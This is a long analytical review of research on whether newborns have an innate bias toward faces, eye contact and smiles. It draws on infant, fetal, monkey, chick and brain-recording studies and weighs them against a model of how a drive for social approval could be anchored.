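Newborns might look at faces because faces are easy to see. Their vision is blurry and works best for large, high-contrast shapes, and a face has several. Researchers can test this by treating a picture as a mathematical sum of wave-like stripes. The picture's amplitude spectrum records how strong the stripes of each width and angle are, and its phase spectrum records how they line up. If only visibility mattered, newborns should look equally at two pictures with the same amplitude spectrum. Morton and Johnson describe an experiment in which Kleiner (1987) gave 48 newborns a choice between a drawn face and a hybrid with the amplitudes of the face but the phases of a lattice. The babies spent 69 percent of their looking time on the face.

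Turning a pattern upside down also leaves its amplitude spectrum unchanged. In *Newborn's Preference for Faces*, Umilta, Simion and Valenza (1996) showed newborns three black squares in a head-shaped outline, upright on one screen and upside down on another. The babies looked much longer at the upright version. Newborns see striped squares more easily than plain ones, and they preferred the striped squares when neither pattern looked like a face. But when the researchers paired an upright face made of plain squares with an upside-down pattern of striped squares, the babies looked longer at the face, for 79.5 seconds compared with 49.1.

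Visibility therefore doesn't fully explain newborns' preference for faces. Newborns might be responding only to the fact that an upright face has more in its upper half than in its lower half. Simion and colleagues had already found that babies one to four days old preferred a T made of five squares to the same T upside down, though neither looks like a face. *Newborns' Preference for Faces* (Turati, Simion and colleagues, 2002) then used three squares in a head-shaped outline to separate the effect of having more in the upper half from the effect of resembling a face.

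| Study | First pattern | Second pattern | Babies | Mean looking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umilta and colleagues | Face | The same face upside down | 20 | 55.6 s and 32.8 s |
| Turati and colleagues | Two squares above one, too lopsided for a face | The same pattern upside down | 16 | 53.9 s and 37.6 s |
| Turati and colleagues | Face | The lopsided pattern, two squares above one | 15 | 41.1 s and 34.7 s (not a reliable difference) |
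| Turati and colleagues | Face squeezed into the lower half of the outline | Upside-down face in the upper half | 15 | 22.9 s and 44.2 s |

The last pair is the strongest evidence against a face detector, because the babies looked almost twice as long at the upside-down face. The third pair is weaker evidence, because a test with only 15 babies could easily miss a modest preference for the face, and the average did lean that way. Turati and colleagues also point out that a preference for top-heavy patterns could explain Kleiner's result, since Kleiner's face was top-heavy and the hybrid was nearly symmetrical. The same preference could explain the result for the plain face and the striped squares, because the striped pattern was bottom-heavy.

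Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested these accounts against each other in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* by reversing the contrast of the patterns. Under light from above, the eyes and mouth are darker than the rest of a face because they lie in hollows. A detector that evolved to find faces should therefore need dark patches on a lighter surface, while a bias toward the fuller half of a pattern should work just as well with white squares on black. In experiments with 105 newborns, the babies preferred the upright pattern when its squares were black on white, but had no preference when the squares were white on black. The researchers worried that the dark outline might have discouraged the babies from looking inside it, so they put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in the white of an eye. The preference returned, with an average of 17.3 looks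 at the upright pattern and 12.1 at the inverted one. Contrast also mattered in similar comparisons using photographs of a woman's face.

This rules out the simplest top-heavy account. The bias also depends on a visible border around the squares, so it isn't just a habit of looking at the upper part of the visual field. Still, these results don't prove that newborns have a template of a face. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski narrowed the best trigger to two candidates, either dark patches where the eyes and mouth would be or a raised surface with more dark patches in its upper half. Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, argues that newborns know far more about faces than a three-dot pattern, based partly on their preference for attractive faces. Johnson and his co-authors think a blurry face layout could explain that preference too.

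Farroni and colleagues argue that whether a bias is for faces depends on how well it picks out faces in a newborn's normal surroundings, not on which card adults think looks more like a face. This makes the dispute somewhat less important. Byrnes's circuit also requires only a bias that picks out faces well in those surroundings.

Not every laboratory has found the preference. Maurer and Young (1983) found it for eye movements but not for head turns, and only when they compared the face with a badly scrambled one. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) failed to replicate it, and in one of their experiments newborns followed a pair of eyes as far as they followed a whole face. Several older studies with still pictures also found no preference. Morton and Johnson argued that CONSPEC responds only to things well off to the side, and that the pictures in one such study, from 1967, were too close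 together. But Umilta and colleagues found a clear preference using still patterns at roughly the same separation. The failures could also be due to chance, since most of these experiments tested few babies and the difference between a face and a scrambled face is not large.

### Eye contact in the first days

Newborns may also respond to eye contact, the cue for the second step toward approval. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002) found that babies two to five days old preferred to look at a face that looked straight at them rather than one whose eyes pointed to the side. The researchers took this as evidence that people are sensitive to eye contact from birth.

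A simpler explanation is that, close up, a face with direct gaze may better match the pattern of dark patches that newborns already favour. When someone looks to the side, the dark part of each eye moves off centre and more white shows on the other side. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski consider both this and a separate detector for direct gaze possible, and leave the question open. If the simpler explanation is right, newborns have a presence cue that happens to work better when someone is looking at them. Byrnes's argument about approval could still hold, because his circuit only has to respond more strongly during eye contact, whatever the reason.

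Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues (2020), in *Premises of social cognition*, tried to remove the difference in contrast. They showed 32 newborns, on average 47 hours old, a 75-second video of a woman talking to them in motherese. For half of the babies she looked into the camera, and for the rest slightly above it, as if at something far away. The same amount of white showed on the left and right of the iris in both cases. Babies looked at the screen for 58.6 seconds when the gaze was direct and 33.1 seconds when it was not. They then saw photographs of the woman and of a stranger. After direct gaze, 12 of 16 babies looked longer at the woman from the video, compared with 6 of 16 after the faraway gaze.

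The result resembles an earlier one with sideways gaze. In *Cues for Early Social Skills*, 10 of 12 newborns looked longer at a familiar woman if she had looked at them while talking, compared with 4 of 12 if she had looked away. The recognition results don't add much, though, because babies who have watched a face for nearly twice as long should be better at recognising it. The difference in watching time is more impressive, but it comes from recordings of two women, who may have moved or spoken differently when they had no camera to look at. Guellaï and colleagues also report that in previous work, newborns came to favour a woman who had looked at them only if she had also spoken.

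The preference for direct gaze also doesn't always appear. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* followed babies at high risk of autism. When shown a face with direct gaze and one with averted gaze, they spent 47 percent of their looking time on the direct gaze at birth, which is about what chance would produce, and 58 percent at four months. Babies at low risk showed no preference at four months. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong, universal attraction to eye contact that lasts from birth, and they don't quite fit Byrnes's suggestion that many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming. But most babies at high risk don't turn out to be autistic, and looking at a picture is much less intense than meeting someone's eyes.

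### Light patterns in the womb

Most of the babies in these experiments were between one and seven days old and had already seen plenty of faces. Turati and colleagues admit that babies might like top-heavy patterns because they resemble the faces they have seen, so their results can't settle what is innate. Reid and colleagues (2017) tested fetuses, which have never seen a face. They shone patterns of light through the mother's abdomen in the last third of pregnancy and watched the fetus on ultrasound. They reported that fetuses turned their heads more toward a pattern that resembled a face.

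Ronga and colleagues (2025) measured eye movements instead, which makes comparison with newborns easier. Three members of the team explain in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight* that the lens of a fetus's eye is visible on ultrasound, so its movements show where the eye turns. The team tested fetuses at about 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. The fetuses moved their eyes more at the two later ages, but they already favoured the face-like pattern at 26 weeks. At that age, the preference was stronger in fetuses whose thalamus, a relay station between the senses and the cortex, had grown more. The researchers call this link exploratory. Hedrih (2025) adds in *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* that fetuses responded more to steady lights than to flashing ones.

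If these findings hold up, they would be the best evidence that the bias doesn't depend on seeing faces. But Ronga and colleagues compared a triangle of lights with the same triangle upside down, so they could not tell a preference for faces from a preference for top-heavy patterns. They also used points of light, whereas newborns in the contrast experiments ignored white squares on black unless the squares had dark centres, so a fetus that prefers three bright dots may not be using the same detector. The mother's tissues also scatter light, and it is uncertain how much of the pattern reaches the fetus's eyes. For now, the masks worn in the delivery room are probably a better reason to think the preference is unlearned.

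### Neonatal imitation and small samples

Research on newborn imitation, a closely related ability, has been wrong, or at least far too confident. Meltzoff and Moore (1977) showed six infants aged 12 to 17 days a blank face for 90 seconds, then four gestures in random order: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers one after another. They concluded that the infants copied the gestures. Another team soon reported that babies could copy facial expressions within days of birth.

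If newborns can copy expressions, they already have a way to match the smile they see to the smile they feel, which would be very useful for learning about approval. Byrnes says little about this matching step. Many theories of social development assumed that newborns can imitate, and some researchers explained the ability by mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal act the same way.

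Other researchers often failed to repeat the finding. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, describes the largest study that followed babies over time, in which Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants on nine gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants imitated none of the gestures at any age. Thirteen prominent researchers blamed the study's methods, but the advice on good methods was contradictory. Some experts wanted the baby never to have seen the experimenter before, while others recommended a session to get acquainted. Meltzoff and Moore had criticised one failed replication for testing only six babies, the same number as in their own first study, and a later review advised against testing more than about 30.

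Davis and colleagues combined 336 results on imitation from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was sizeable, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the studies disagreed widely. None of the thirteen differences in method that they examined could explain the disagreement, but the university where the researchers worked did. Some laboratories may have a skill or procedure that nobody has written down. Or newborns may not imitate, and the average may reflect the many choices researchers make about which behaviour to count and which results to report. Even sticking out the tongue, the gesture with the strongest evidence, may just be something babies do when they are excited.

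The experiments on faces have some of the same weaknesses. Each comparison in the table above is based on 15 to 20 babies. For the last comparison, Turati and colleagues dropped 10 of the 25 babies they recruited, mostly because of crying, fussing or drowsiness. Farroni and colleagues left out another 44 babies, 20 of them because they looked almost entirely to one side. Many of the key results came from groups in Padua and London, which sometimes worked together.

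Still, the evidence that newborns prefer faces seems much stronger than the evidence that they imitate. Researchers in several countries have found the preference using quite different methods, and judging which of two screens a baby is looking at leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether it has copied a gesture. The contrast experiments also contradicted a prediction of the rival account. There is less evidence for a separate preference for direct gaze, and a large study across many laboratories could still overturn that finding.

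### Small biases and a lot of learning

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes is one of the main critics of neonatal imitation, but she accepts that people inherit a bias toward faces. In a profile by IAST, a research institute in Toulouse, she describes how a small bias could grow into a social skill. Babies start by looking at faces and soon learn to follow another person's gaze. Later they follow it more readily if the person has first looked them in the eye, which lets adults direct what they learn. Heyes thinks that people acquire even theory of mind through instruction and conversation, much as they learn to read.

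Heyes's position is almost the opposite of Carruthers's and closer to Byrnes's, since she and Byrnes both rely on crude inherited mechanisms and powerful learning. She also thinks that humans inherit a stronger motivation for social reward than chimpanzees do, so she doesn't treat the wish for approval as purely cultural. But something still has to trigger that motivation, and her account leaves open whether it is a face, a smile, or the food and warmth that come with them.

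### What longer looking means

The fact that babies look at faces early does not show that the face itself is the trigger. In these experiments, a "preference" means only that a baby turned farther toward one pattern or looked at it for longer. Morton and Johnson warn that it implies no wish or motive, and that newborns need not have any idea of what a face means. They also mention that a checkerboard designed to be as visible as possible to newborns drew far more looks than their drawing of a face.

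Looking can also go up or down for reasons unrelated to liking. In Morton and Johnson's experiments, 12 of 15 babies aged 19 weeks looked less at a still drawing of a face than at any of the scrambled versions, most likely because faces had become familiar and the drawing was dull. When the features moved, babies of about that age again preferred the face. By contrast, newborns tested by Guellaï and colleagues looked longer at a familiar woman than at a new one. Looking time is a poor measure of reward if either familiarity or novelty can increase it.

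For Byrnes's model, the newborn results support a detector for the presence of people and, less firmly, an extra response when someone looks straight at the baby. They don't show whether smiles are innate signs of pleasure, because babies should favour faces and direct gaze whether or not they are. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a review of behavioural studies, reports that newborns prefer happy faces only when the gaze is direct, but this finding is also about where they look.

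To test whether faces are rewarding, an experiment could let newborns bring a face into view by sucking harder on a dummy, then compare how hard they suck for upright and upside-down faces. None of these experiments could test for approval, because three black squares on a card can't express pleasure at something the baby has done.

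## Animals reared without faces, people born blind, and recordings from the brain

Raising a baby without sight of faces would help show whether newborns' preference for them is unlearned, but it would be unethical. Researchers have raised monkeys this way, and two such experiments led to opposite conclusions about whether interest in faces is innate.

### Monkeys raised without faces

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes ten infant monkeys who were kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months, then shown photographs. The monkeys preferred faces, whether human or monkey, and could tell individuals of either species apart. Each monkey then spent a month seeing either human faces or monkey faces. It soon became good at telling apart faces of the kind it had seen, but had great difficulty with the other kind. This fits Morton and Johnson's idea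 of a crude bias toward any face, which experience then narrows.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) reports a very different result in three rhesus monkeys. People in welders' masks raised them by hand and played with them several times a day. The monkeys had colourful toys and a furry dummy that moved when they did. They could hear and smell other monkeys in the room, but a curtain hid those monkeys from view. When the three were about three months old, the team began tracking their gaze as they looked at photographs. In the 19 photographs that clearly showed both faces and hands, the face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

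The team also scanned the monkeys with functional MRI (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Normal monkeys have face patches by about 200 days of age. These are small areas of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, that respond more to faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had no consistent face patches, but they had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, so the deprivation had not damaged their vision in general.

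Arcaro and colleagues conclude that neither face patches nor the habit of looking at faces is innate. They think infants learn to look at faces because doing so brings rewards. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field from birth, and the patches then form in the part that represents the centre, because a face falls there when an infant looks straight at it.

| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
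|---|---|---|
| Deprived animals | Ten Japanese macaques | Three rhesus macaques |
| When they saw test pictures | Before the 6 to 24 months of deprivation ended | From about 3 months to about a year of age |
| Main comparison | Faces and objects | Faces and hands in the same photograph |
| Reported result | A preference for faces | A preference for hands, and no face patches |

Statistics may explain part of the conflict. According to Arcaro and colleagues, Sugita's deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. Sugita's normally reared monkeys passed both tests. If Arcaro and colleagues are right, Sugita's evidence is much weaker than it first appears. But with only ten animals, a real preference could easily fail to reach significance. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues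 (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, still count the experiment as evidence for an innate response.

The choice of pictures matters too. A monkey can prefer faces to objects and still prefer hands to faces, especially if it has spent its life playing with people who showed it their hands but never their faces. Arcaro and colleagues report that their face-deprived monkeys showed no special interest in faces, but every photograph in that analysis also contained a hand, which would have drawn the monkeys' eyes away from the face.

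The monkeys may also have been too old. Arcaro and colleagues showed them no pictures of faces in the first 90 days, to preserve the deprivation. In humans, the newborn bias in tracking faces fades within a month or two, and macaques grow up faster. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, treat five years of human life as comparable to about 450 days of a macaque's, which would make a 90-day-old macaque roughly equivalent to a one-year-old child. An innate bias could have faded by then. Sgadò and colleagues also cite research on rhesus monkeys raised without faces that found signs of a crude early response at three weeks. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Sugita's monkeys were even older.

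Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, draw almost the opposite conclusion from Arcaro's normal monkeys. Those monkeys looked at faces well before they had face patches, so something else must have been directing their eyes, and it could be an innate detector below the cortex. On this view, the detector operates only briefly early in life, and a year without faces disrupts the development that should have followed. Arcaro and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and replied that a predisposition that disappears without experience of faces is weak and difficult to distinguish from learning. This is a fair point about the adult brain, but a weak and short-lived bias could still matter a lot for a drive toward approval, as long as it works in the weeks when an infant starts learning about people.

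The effects of the deprivation lasted for years. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) tested three monkeys raised this way, after one had been seeing faces for two years, one for three and one for five. Only the monkey with five years' experience had lost its bias toward hands. Neurons in the temporal cortex of all three still responded to a mixture of faces and hands. From the activity of such neurons in normal monkeys, the researchers could work out which of 18 monkeys was in a picture and whether its expression was threatening or neutral, but they could do neither with the deprived monkeys. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of this research, raises the possibility of a critical period for learning about faces, like the one for imprinting in chicks.

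The temporal cortex, then, seems to need early experience to represent expressions properly, but there could still be a simpler detector for expressions elsewhere in the brain. To find one, researchers would have to watch how a face-deprived monkey reacts to the first threatening or friendly face it sees.

Arcaro and colleagues also report, without giving measurements, that all three monkeys settled normally into groups of other juveniles after the experiment. If so, monkeys can develop ordinary social motivation with almost no experience of faces, presumably through touch, sound, smell and play.

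### Chicks that have never seen a face

Newly hatched chicks provide a cleaner test. Researchers can keep the eggs and hatchlings in complete darkness, which Sgadò and colleagues say would harm the visual system of many mammals but does not harm a chick's. Chicks can also see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers don't need to deprive them of anything for months.

Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, put such chicks in a runway with a photograph of a human face at one end and visual noise with the same colours and mixture of coarse and fine detail at the other. The chicks tended to approach the face and stay near it. Human newborns who saw the same two pictures turned toward the face more often and looked at it for longer. In earlier experiments that the team reviews, chicks preferred a schematic face even to equally top-heavy patterns.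 Human newborns showed no reliable preference in a similar comparison by Turati and colleagues.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara also describe recordings from single neurons in a higher brain area of young chicks that had never seen a face. These neurons responded strongly to three features arranged like a face, and much less when the arrangement was upside down or lopsided. This is the most direct evidence that a brain can develop a face detector without exposure to faces. However, Kobylkov and Vallortigara caution that these bird neurons may have little to do with the face areas of mammals.

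The chick's detector needs some experience to develop, but not experience of faces. In one experiment reviewed by Rosa Salva and colleagues, chicks began to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box only two to five hours after exercise, handling or the sound of a hen's calls. The detector is also very crude. Chicks liked the head of a stuffed hen as much as the whole bird, and a stuffed polecat as much as a hen, so the detector does not distinguish friendly animals from dangerous ones. Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, although they get no care from their parents, so a bias toward faces need not have evolved for social life.

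Chicks may also be sensitive to whether other animals face each other. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, female chicks stayed closer to a pair of hen silhouettes that faced each other than to a pair that stood back to back. This would be an innate cue that two others are interacting, rather than a direction cue, because neither hen was attending to the chick.

### People who have never seen a smile

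People blind from birth have never seen a face, a glance or a smile. If such sights were the only anchor for a learned sense of approval, they should have great difficulty acquiring one. Byrnes remarks that they seem to have normal social intuitions, which suggests that they don't have this difficulty, although the remark is an impression rather than a measurement.

Brain scans provide firmer evidence that the brain's treatment of faces doesn't depend entirely on sight. Powell and colleagues describe experiments in which people born blind listened to sounds made by faces, including laughing, chewing, whistling and blowing a kiss. The areas that respond to faces in sighted people responded more to these sounds than to sounds from the environment. The pattern of blind people's responses to sounds was so similar to the pattern in sighted people watching films that researchers could use it to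 tell whether a sighted person was watching faces or scenes. The pattern appeared even in people born without eyes, whose brains had never received a signal from a retina.

These findings count against the view that face areas form only where images of faces keep falling on the visual map. They don't show that laughter is an innate sign of pleasure. Chewing isn't a friendly sound, so these areas may respond to anything that comes from a face, regardless of the person's mood. The participants had also had years to learn what laughter means.

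Still, a blind infant has cues for each of the four steps toward detecting approval. A voice or a hand shows that someone is there. A parent who picks the infant up is almost certainly attending to it, so touch may be an even better sign than eye contact that the parent's attention is on the infant. Laughter and a warm tone can indicate pleasure, and the infant can feel or hear whether they follow what it has just done. Being held could therefore take the place of eye contact in Byrnes's argument about approval.

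So vision cannot be the only possible anchor, but voice and touch may not fully replace it. The best evidence would come from blind children's development. If they began to smile at voices at the usual age and worked as hard to get a laugh as sighted children do, hearing alone would seem to be enough. If their social smiling came later or depended mostly on touch, that would suggest sight normally adds something. A delay in theory of mind would be harder to interpret, because blind children also miss much of the evidence about what other people can see and know.

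### Fast responses in the midbrain

Byrnes's proposal and the CONSPEC theory both predict a face detector in or near the superior colliculus. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, recorded 222 neurons there in two adult macaques. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while pictures appeared off to one side. The 150 pictures were divided equally among faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. The team matched the five groups for contrast, size and amount of fine detail, so that these differences could not explain a preference for faces.

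The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared. At 60 milliseconds, about half of them responded differently to different kinds of picture, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. A computer program could use the neurons' activity at that moment to classify pictures as faces or non-faces with about 80 percent accuracy. Preferences for other kinds of object became common only after about 110 milliseconds.

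The superior colliculus responds to faces faster than the face patches do. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024) recorded from both areas in the same animal for *Face-related activity in superior colliculus and temporal cortex of primates*. For faces off to one side, the preference for faces typically appeared after 42 milliseconds in the superior colliculus and 93 in the temporal cortex. At 50 milliseconds, 49 percent of the neurons in the superior colliculus favoured faces, compared with 12 percent in the face patch. A detector like this would help turn the eyes toward a face that is still a blur at the edge of vision.

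The team expected the signal to come straight from the eye, since the retina connects directly to the superior colliculus. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, had interpreted their recordings the same way. In those recordings, three dark blobs on a bright oval produced the fastest responses. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey*, also proposed that the superior colliculus contains an innate face detector.

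To test this, Yu and colleagues silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay between the eye and the visual cortex, with a drug. If signals about faces took the direct route, the preference should have survived. Instead, almost all visual responses disappeared in the 114 neurons they recorded. The monkeys also failed to look at 90 percent of targets in the affected part of their vision, up from 13 percent. No known pathway runs from this relay to the superior colliculus in primates, so the signals most likely pass through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive input from the eyes.

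The experiment makes a purely subcortical face detector unlikely in adult monkeys. It doesn't reveal a special route for faces, because responses to hands and objects vanished along with responses to faces. The direct connection from the eye may matter more in newborns, whose cortex is immature, but that is speculation. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, one of the researchers says the purpose of the direct connection is now an open question.

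This route is awkward for Byrnes, because he counts the cortex as part of the Learning Subsystem. If his face detector depends on signals from the cortex, it seems to depend on something learned. The team's own model suggests a way around the problem. It represents the primary visual cortex as a set of simple filters, each of which responds to edges of a certain size and angle in one part of the picture. A second layer adds up their outputs and reports a face if the total is high enough:

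$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of filter $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\theta$ is the threshold. This distinguished faces from other pictures about 80 percent of the time, about as well as the early response of the real neurons.

Genes could plausibly specify such weights. Arcaro and colleagues note that the primary visual cortex already has an orderly map at birth, with neurons arranged by the angle of the edges they respond to most strongly. The signal for a dark patch at the upper left therefore arises in a fairly predictable place, unlike the signal for "Mother likes what I made". But the researchers found suitable weights by training the model on examples, so the model doesn't show that genes specify them. A monkey might also learn its weights from experience.

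The recorded monkeys were adults with years of experience of faces. Vlad Ayzenberg, an outside researcher, told The Transmitter that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the debate about development. The neurons' early activity also distinguished upright faces from upside-down ones only 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, although this is the distinction newborn babies make most reliably. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that earlier recordings from the superior colliculus found no difference between upright and inverted face-like patterns. A slight difference spread over many neurons could still bias where a newborn looks, but nobody has shown that these neurons are responsible.

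Richard Krauzlis, who leads the laboratory, believes the circuit may drive the development of the face patches (National Eye Institute, *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit*, 2024). Recordings from the superior colliculus of monkeys raised like Arcaro's would be a good test. If the neurons still favoured faces, the detector would be innate and the failure would lie in the cortex. If they didn't, the midbrain would also have to learn about faces.

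The laboratory has since looked for responses to expressions. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) reports that 10 to 15 percent of the neurons responded differently to different expressions after about 50 milliseconds, most of them most strongly to threat or fear. A fuller analysis, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), separates these neurons into two groups with little overlap. In one group a preference for threat appears quickly, and in the other a preference for fear appears more slowly.

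If these responses are innate, the midbrain can detect more than the presence of a face, which would count against the view that people have to learn the meaning of every expression. However, the responses are to signs of danger, and neither analysis identifies a group of neurons that responds most strongly to friendly faces. Detecting threats quickly has an obvious survival advantage, while taking a few tenths of a second longer to recognize a friendly face does little harm. An approval drive may therefore have an innate visual cue for punishment but not for reward. Even then, detecting threats is a poor way to recognize ordinary disapproval, such as a mother's disappointment.

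### Brain activity in newborns and infants

Nobody can record single neurons in healthy babies, but electroencephalography (EEG) can pick up the combined activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. Buiatti and colleagues (2019) used EEG with babies one to four days old. As Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe the results, the babies' brains responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted or scrambled one, and being top-heavy did not explain the difference. The response seemed to come partly from the cortex, in areas similar to those that process faces in adults. If so, the cortex takes part in face detection almost from birth. But EEG gives only a rough idea of where activity arises, and the cortex may have been passing on a signal from deeper in the brain.

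Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, tested even younger babies, about five hours old on average. Hospital staff tried to keep their faces at least 20 to 30 centimetres away from the babies beforehand. Each baby saw one woman's face for a minute, then a random sequence of that face, new faces and a chessboard. The babies' brain responses differed between the familiar face and the new ones, and between faces and the chessboard. Only 11 of the 23 babies gave usable recordings, and a chessboard differs from a face in so many ways that the second difference is weak evidence of a response specific to faces. The difference between familiar and new faces suggests that a newborn can learn something about a face in a minute. If so, even evidence from the first day of life may include some learning.

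The researchers also speculate that fetuses learn the layout of a face by touching their own. That would make the newborn preference partly learned, though not from sight. Such learning seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because chicks and tortoises have a similar bias.

fMRI gives a more precise location, but it requires a baby to lie still, awake, in a noisy scanner. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) describe how their team eventually collected usable data from 65 infants aged two to nine months, who watched films of faces, bodies, toys and landscapes. They concentrated on three areas that respond to faces for different reasons in adults.

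| Area | What it seems to contribute in adults |
|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | Recognising that something is a face, and whose it is |
| Superior temporal sulcus | Following changing expressions, and voices, including laughter |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Registering what a person or event means to the viewer |

In infants of two to five months, all three areas already responded more to faces than to anything else, and none seemed to be ahead of the others. This was unexpected because the sensory parts of the cortex mature first and the prefrontal cortex last, so the medial prefrontal cortex should have developed its response much later than the fusiform area. An earlier scan of a few infants had found no area that responded more to faces than to objects. Normal macaques don't have clear face patches until about 200 days, even though they mature faster than humans, so either the species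 differ or the scans of young monkeys were not sensitive enough.

These scans show that the infant brain treats faces as more than shapes from very early on, but they can't show that the responses are innate, because a two-month-old has already spent many hours with faces. Saxe and Kosakowski also review studies that used light shone through the skull to measure blood flow near the surface of the brain. At four months, both the superior temporal sulcus and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when a face turned to look at the infant than when it turned further away. The more strongly an infant's medial prefrontal cortex responded to a smiling face, the more the infant later preferred that person. This is one of the few findings to connect a brain response to a smile with something like liking, but it is a correlation, and by then infants have had time to learn what smiles mean.

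The medial prefrontal cortex is also a reasonable place to look for the learned concept of pleasure in Byrnes's model. In adults, activity patterns there that distinguish happy faces from sad ones also distinguish cartoons in which a shape succeeds or makes friends from cartoons in which it fails or is shut out. The other two areas don't generalise in this way. Byrnes's predictor needs a pattern like this that represents pleasure whatever the evidence for it, but the pattern would also have to be active when the observers themselves are pleased.

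### Could the reward come before the detector?

Powell and colleagues use much of this evidence to propose that infants find friendly, responsive interaction rewarding and look at faces to get it. This reverses the order in the usual explanation and in Byrnes's model, which starts with the detectors and adds the reward. Powell and colleagues accept that a crude face detector probably guides a newborn's first looks. But within weeks, infants become less interested in drawings of faces and choose partners who respond to them.

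On this account, a face is something like Barto's secondary reinforcer. Its value comes from the stroking, high-pitched speech and well-timed responses that accompany it. Arcaro and colleagues also believe that infants learn to look at faces because of what comes with them, but Powell and colleagues give the medial prefrontal cortex a leading role. It might only keep infants looking at faces, which would give the visual cortex plenty of practice. Or it might have innate connections to the future face areas and strengthen their responses whenever an interaction is going well. The second version would help explain why these areas respond to laughter in people born blind.

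Powell and colleagues support the social part of their argument with an experiment on infant macaques raised by people. All the infants got the same amount of handling, but only some had a caregiver who looked into their eyes and smacked her lips, a friendly gesture among macaques. Those infants later showed more interest in social contact. This is evidence that friendly face-to-face contact matters for development, but the lip-smacking may have been rewarding from the start or may have become so through the play that went with it.

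The proposal has difficulties. Most of the evidence about the medial prefrontal cortex comes from infants of four months or older, but infants prefer responsive partners weeks or months earlier. Scans of infant macaques showed no response to faces there, though the equipment sat over the back of the head and most of the pictures were still photographs of strangers. Arcaro's monkeys are also a problem. Their masked carers played with them every day, and hands were the most expressive thing they could see. If responsive interaction determines what the face areas specialise in, those areas might have come to respond to hands instead, but the hand areas stayed roughly where they are in normal monkeys. Perhaps hands don't respond quickly or subtly enough to substitute for a face.

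A similar experiment could test the proposal. If the proposal is right, infant monkeys that often see photographs of faces and get juice for looking at them, but never interact with a face, should develop abnormal face areas. If their carers communicate through another display, such as a panel of lights that responds to everything the infant does, the face areas should specialise in that display.

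Even if Powell and colleagues are right, the brain still needs an innate way to recognise a good interaction before it can reward one. The possible cues they mention include gentle touch, high-pitched speech and a partner's timely responses, all of which a blind infant can detect. Their proposal would therefore move the innate anchor from the face to cues like these. It would also tie the anchor more closely to approval, since an infant can see the face of someone who is ignoring them, but a partner who keeps responding warmly to what the infant does is at least paying attention and probably enjoying it.

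## Experiments on smiles, laughter and tone of voice as signs and as rewards

Infants can detect a partner's warmth only through cues, and apart from touch the main candidates are smiles, laughter and tone of voice. Experiments can test whether infants recognise each cue as a good sign without learning to, and whether they find it rewarding.

### Smiles in the first months

The best-known evidence for an early response to smiles comes from Farroni and colleagues (2007), who showed newborns photographs of faces in pairs. According to *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth* (Addabbo, Longhi and colleagues, 2018), the babies looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one, but had no preference between a fearful face and a neutral one and didn't seem to tell them apart. *The interaction between gaze direction and facial expressions in newborns* (Rigato, Menon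 and colleagues, 2011) compared happy faces with neutral ones and found that newborns preferred the happy faces only when the gaze was direct.

Smiles could come out ahead in these comparisons just because they are easy to see. A broad smile shows a row of white teeth, and newborns see high contrast best. The same problem arises with older infants. According to *Affect perception in infants*, part of the online notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, infants of four to eight months can tell smiling faces from scowling ones, but seem to do it by the teeth.

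Addabbo and colleagues reduced this advantage by using videos in which a woman's neutral face changed into a smile or a look of disgust over about four and a half seconds. Both expressions narrow the eyes and open the mouth. Eighteen newborns, on average 44 hours old, watched the two side by side. They looked at the smile for 68.6 seconds and at the disgust for 79.4, but the difference was not reliable. A second group of 18 watched one expression until they lost interest, and then saw both. They looked at the new expression for longer, 30.7 seconds compared with 22.8, and 13 of the 18 babies did so individually.

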